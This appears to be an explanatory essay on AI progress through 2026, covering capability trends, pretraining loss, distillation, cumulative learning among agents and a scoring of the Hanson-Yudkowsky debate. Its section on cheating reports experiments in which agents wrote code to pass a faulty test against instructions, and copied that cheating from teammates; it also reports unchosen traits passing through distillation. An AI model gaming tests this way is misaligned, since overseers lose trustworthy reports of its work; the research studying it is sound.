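Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, about twice the earlier rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a similar change in three of four measures. The exception was a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum discussion from early 2026, that length was growing about tenfold a year.

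Pretraining has also begun to improve quickly again. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). METR fitted two straight lines to the figures. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The loss was measured on OpenAI's own computer code, and the faster rate is based on less than a year of models.

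Nobody outside OpenAI knows the cause. One possibility is that AI now does enough of the research to speed it up. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described the model behind the change as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then apply those improvements together, using computing power that had become available in the meantime. That would be the delayed jump Ngo described, in which an idea has a larger effect because developers use it late.

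The break may also be partly a measurement error, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested the models on little text and changed how it split text into tokens along the way. The Capabilities Index shows no matching break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR proposed in December, as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning.

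Anthropic's progress also sped up in late 2025, and many people attributed this to AI help with programming. In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI had a similar doubling in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it. Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, in which case the same improvement caused both accelerations. Anthropic has since published its own loss curve in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which outsiders can compare with OpenAI's. None of the proposed explanations requires a new architecture, but OpenAI has not disclosed enough to rule one out.

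### How AI systems copy one another

What a model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with the file can copy it exactly, and copies of copies need not lose anything. So one expensive training run can produce thousands of equally skilled models, whereas a human expert has to teach each apprentice separately, and some apprentices fail to learn. But exact copies also make the same mistakes and provide no new variants to choose from.

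A weaker model can also learn by training on a stronger one's outputs, which is called distillation. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the computing power. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions from its R1 model, to train smaller models. One of them scored 72.6 per cent on a mathematics competition, while a model of the same size trained by its own trial and error scored 47 per cent. Copying worked better, but it relied on methods that R1 had already developed in its own training.

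Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody chose. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model, trained only on those lists, named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before the training. The effect largely disappeared when the two models were built from different base models. The second model copied a preference that had nothing to do with the task, like the boy who copies the thickness of his uncle's bow along with the plait of its sinew.

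Duplication and distillation are cumulative culture only if someone adds improvements between copies. Jonathan Cook and colleagues gave an early demonstration of improvements accumulating this way in *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024). They trained agents by reinforcement learning on simple tasks, such as remembering a sequence or finding goals in the right order. Each generation could watch the one before it but also had to explore for itself. Over several generations, the agents did better than a single agent with the same total experience. This held both when each generation learned by changing its weights and when the weights stayed fixed and agents used only their memory of the current task. Each task had a best possible answer, so the agents met only the weaker definition of cumulative culture.

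In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of programming agents. It repeatedly picks an agent, has it rewrite its own tools and instructions, and adds the new version to the archive if it still works. After 80 rounds, the share of real software problems that the best agent solved had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. All the agents used the same language model, with unchanged weights, so the improvement came entirely from accumulated changes to their tools and instructions.

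Written notes are a less reliable way to accumulate knowledge, because models don't always copy them accurately. Qizheng Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model keep notes on what it had learned and rewrite them as it went along. At one point it condensed more than 18,000 tokens of notes to 122, and its accuracy fell from 66.7 to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent it achieved without notes. Their method, *Agentic Context Engineering*, got better results by adding and editing short entries instead of rewriting everything.

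People can also learn from machines. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) gave people a puzzle in which the best strategy was to accept early losses. Only one of 600 people in the all-human groups discovered this strategy. In 15 other groups, the first generation included three machine players that had found it, and people in nine of these groups were still using it four generations later.

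### How cheating spreads between agents

Machines can copy bad practices as readily as good ones. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent had to write a program, but a correct program would fail because one of the tests was faulty. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code to satisfy the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

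When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34 per cent of the agents that saw a cheat still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

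In one experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so this was closer to emulation than to imitation. Some of the agents may have learned that cheating was allowed rather than how to do it. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen another agent do so. Either way, the agents wrongly treated acceptance as evidence that a method worked. Thompson's sorting experiment showed that a population can preserve rare good methods if learners choose well whom to copy, but the same process preserves bad methods when the measure of success is faulty.

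The spread of cheating had limits. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In one experiment a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning from an honest teammate and two after a second. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, against 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Cheating therefore spread easily within a team but much less so to successors. The experiments are artificial, since every task had one faulty test and Vaid usually planted the first cheat.

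### Scoring Hanson and Yudkowsky

Most of the predictions below come from the 2008 debate and its sequel in 2011.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will human-level AI arrive? | In a century or more (2019) | Would not name a decade | Looks far closer than a century |
| What matters most? | Computing power and knowledge | Better algorithms | Computing power, data and training, after one major change in design |
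| Is Cyc, a hand-built store of facts, promising? | Yes | No | Leading models do not need it |
| Which comes first, AI or a simulated human brain? | Slightly favoured the brain | AI | AI is far ahead |
| Will AI projects share improvements easily? | Yes, as designs converge | No | Mostly yes |
| Will one project suddenly leave all others behind? | Very unlikely | Likely | Has not happened |

Hanson's timeline is the worst miss. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that human-level AI was at least a century away, perhaps several, and that the current boom did not look different from earlier ones. Strictly, the forecast can't be proved wrong until such AI exists. But within seven years AI was proving long-standing conjectures and completing long programming tasks, which is hard to reconcile with human-level AI still being a century away. He had relied on researchers' estimates of how far their fields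 had come, and reasoned that if decades of work had covered only half the distance, the rest was unlikely to take five years. That assumes fairly steady progress, but the computing power used for leading models has since grown fivefold a year.

Hanson was also wrong about what kind of knowledge AI needed. He admired Cyc, whose builders entered facts by hand, and thought intelligence consisted of many specialised tools. Instead, one general method learned what it needed from ordinary text, and much the same architecture now works for images and speech. Hanson said he might change his view of intelligence if he saw examples of single innovations that greatly improved performance. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the transformer is such an example.

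His emphasis on computing power and content has held up much better. In 2011 he wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously, which fairly describes much of what followed. Yudkowsky estimated in 2008 that a mind about as capable as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer of the time, perhaps even one from 1996. Nobody has shown this is impossible, but anyone who relied on this estimate would not have expected companies to need data centres that use as much power as a city.

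Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, right to expect AI before simulated brains, and wise not to commit to dates. He also deserves some credit for the transformer, since he had argued that a change in design could improve many abilities at once. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from modest in small models to enormous in large ones, so the new design and the growth in computing power each made the other more valuable, and neither man's account had given enough credit to both.

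Yudkowsky also expected the benefits of a better design to stay with the project that found it. But Google published the transformer, and its competitors built their businesses on it. He had argued that AIs would struggle to exchange what they had learned because each would represent it differently. That is partly true, since developers generally can't combine the weights of separately trained models. But they can train one model on another's outputs, much as people learn from each other's words, and they can merge models that share a starting point.

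Yudkowsky's central prediction, that one AI would suddenly pull far ahead, has had no support so far. OpenAI moved ahead after 2024 and Anthropic then caught up, which is closer to what Hanson expected. But Yudkowsky was describing what happens once AI can do AI research largely by itself, and Epoch AI considers it plausible but uncertain that such research would be self-reinforcing. The smooth trends of the past decade don't settle that question. When OpenAI published its loss figures, with a list of what models could do at each level of loss, Yudkowsky replied that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level.
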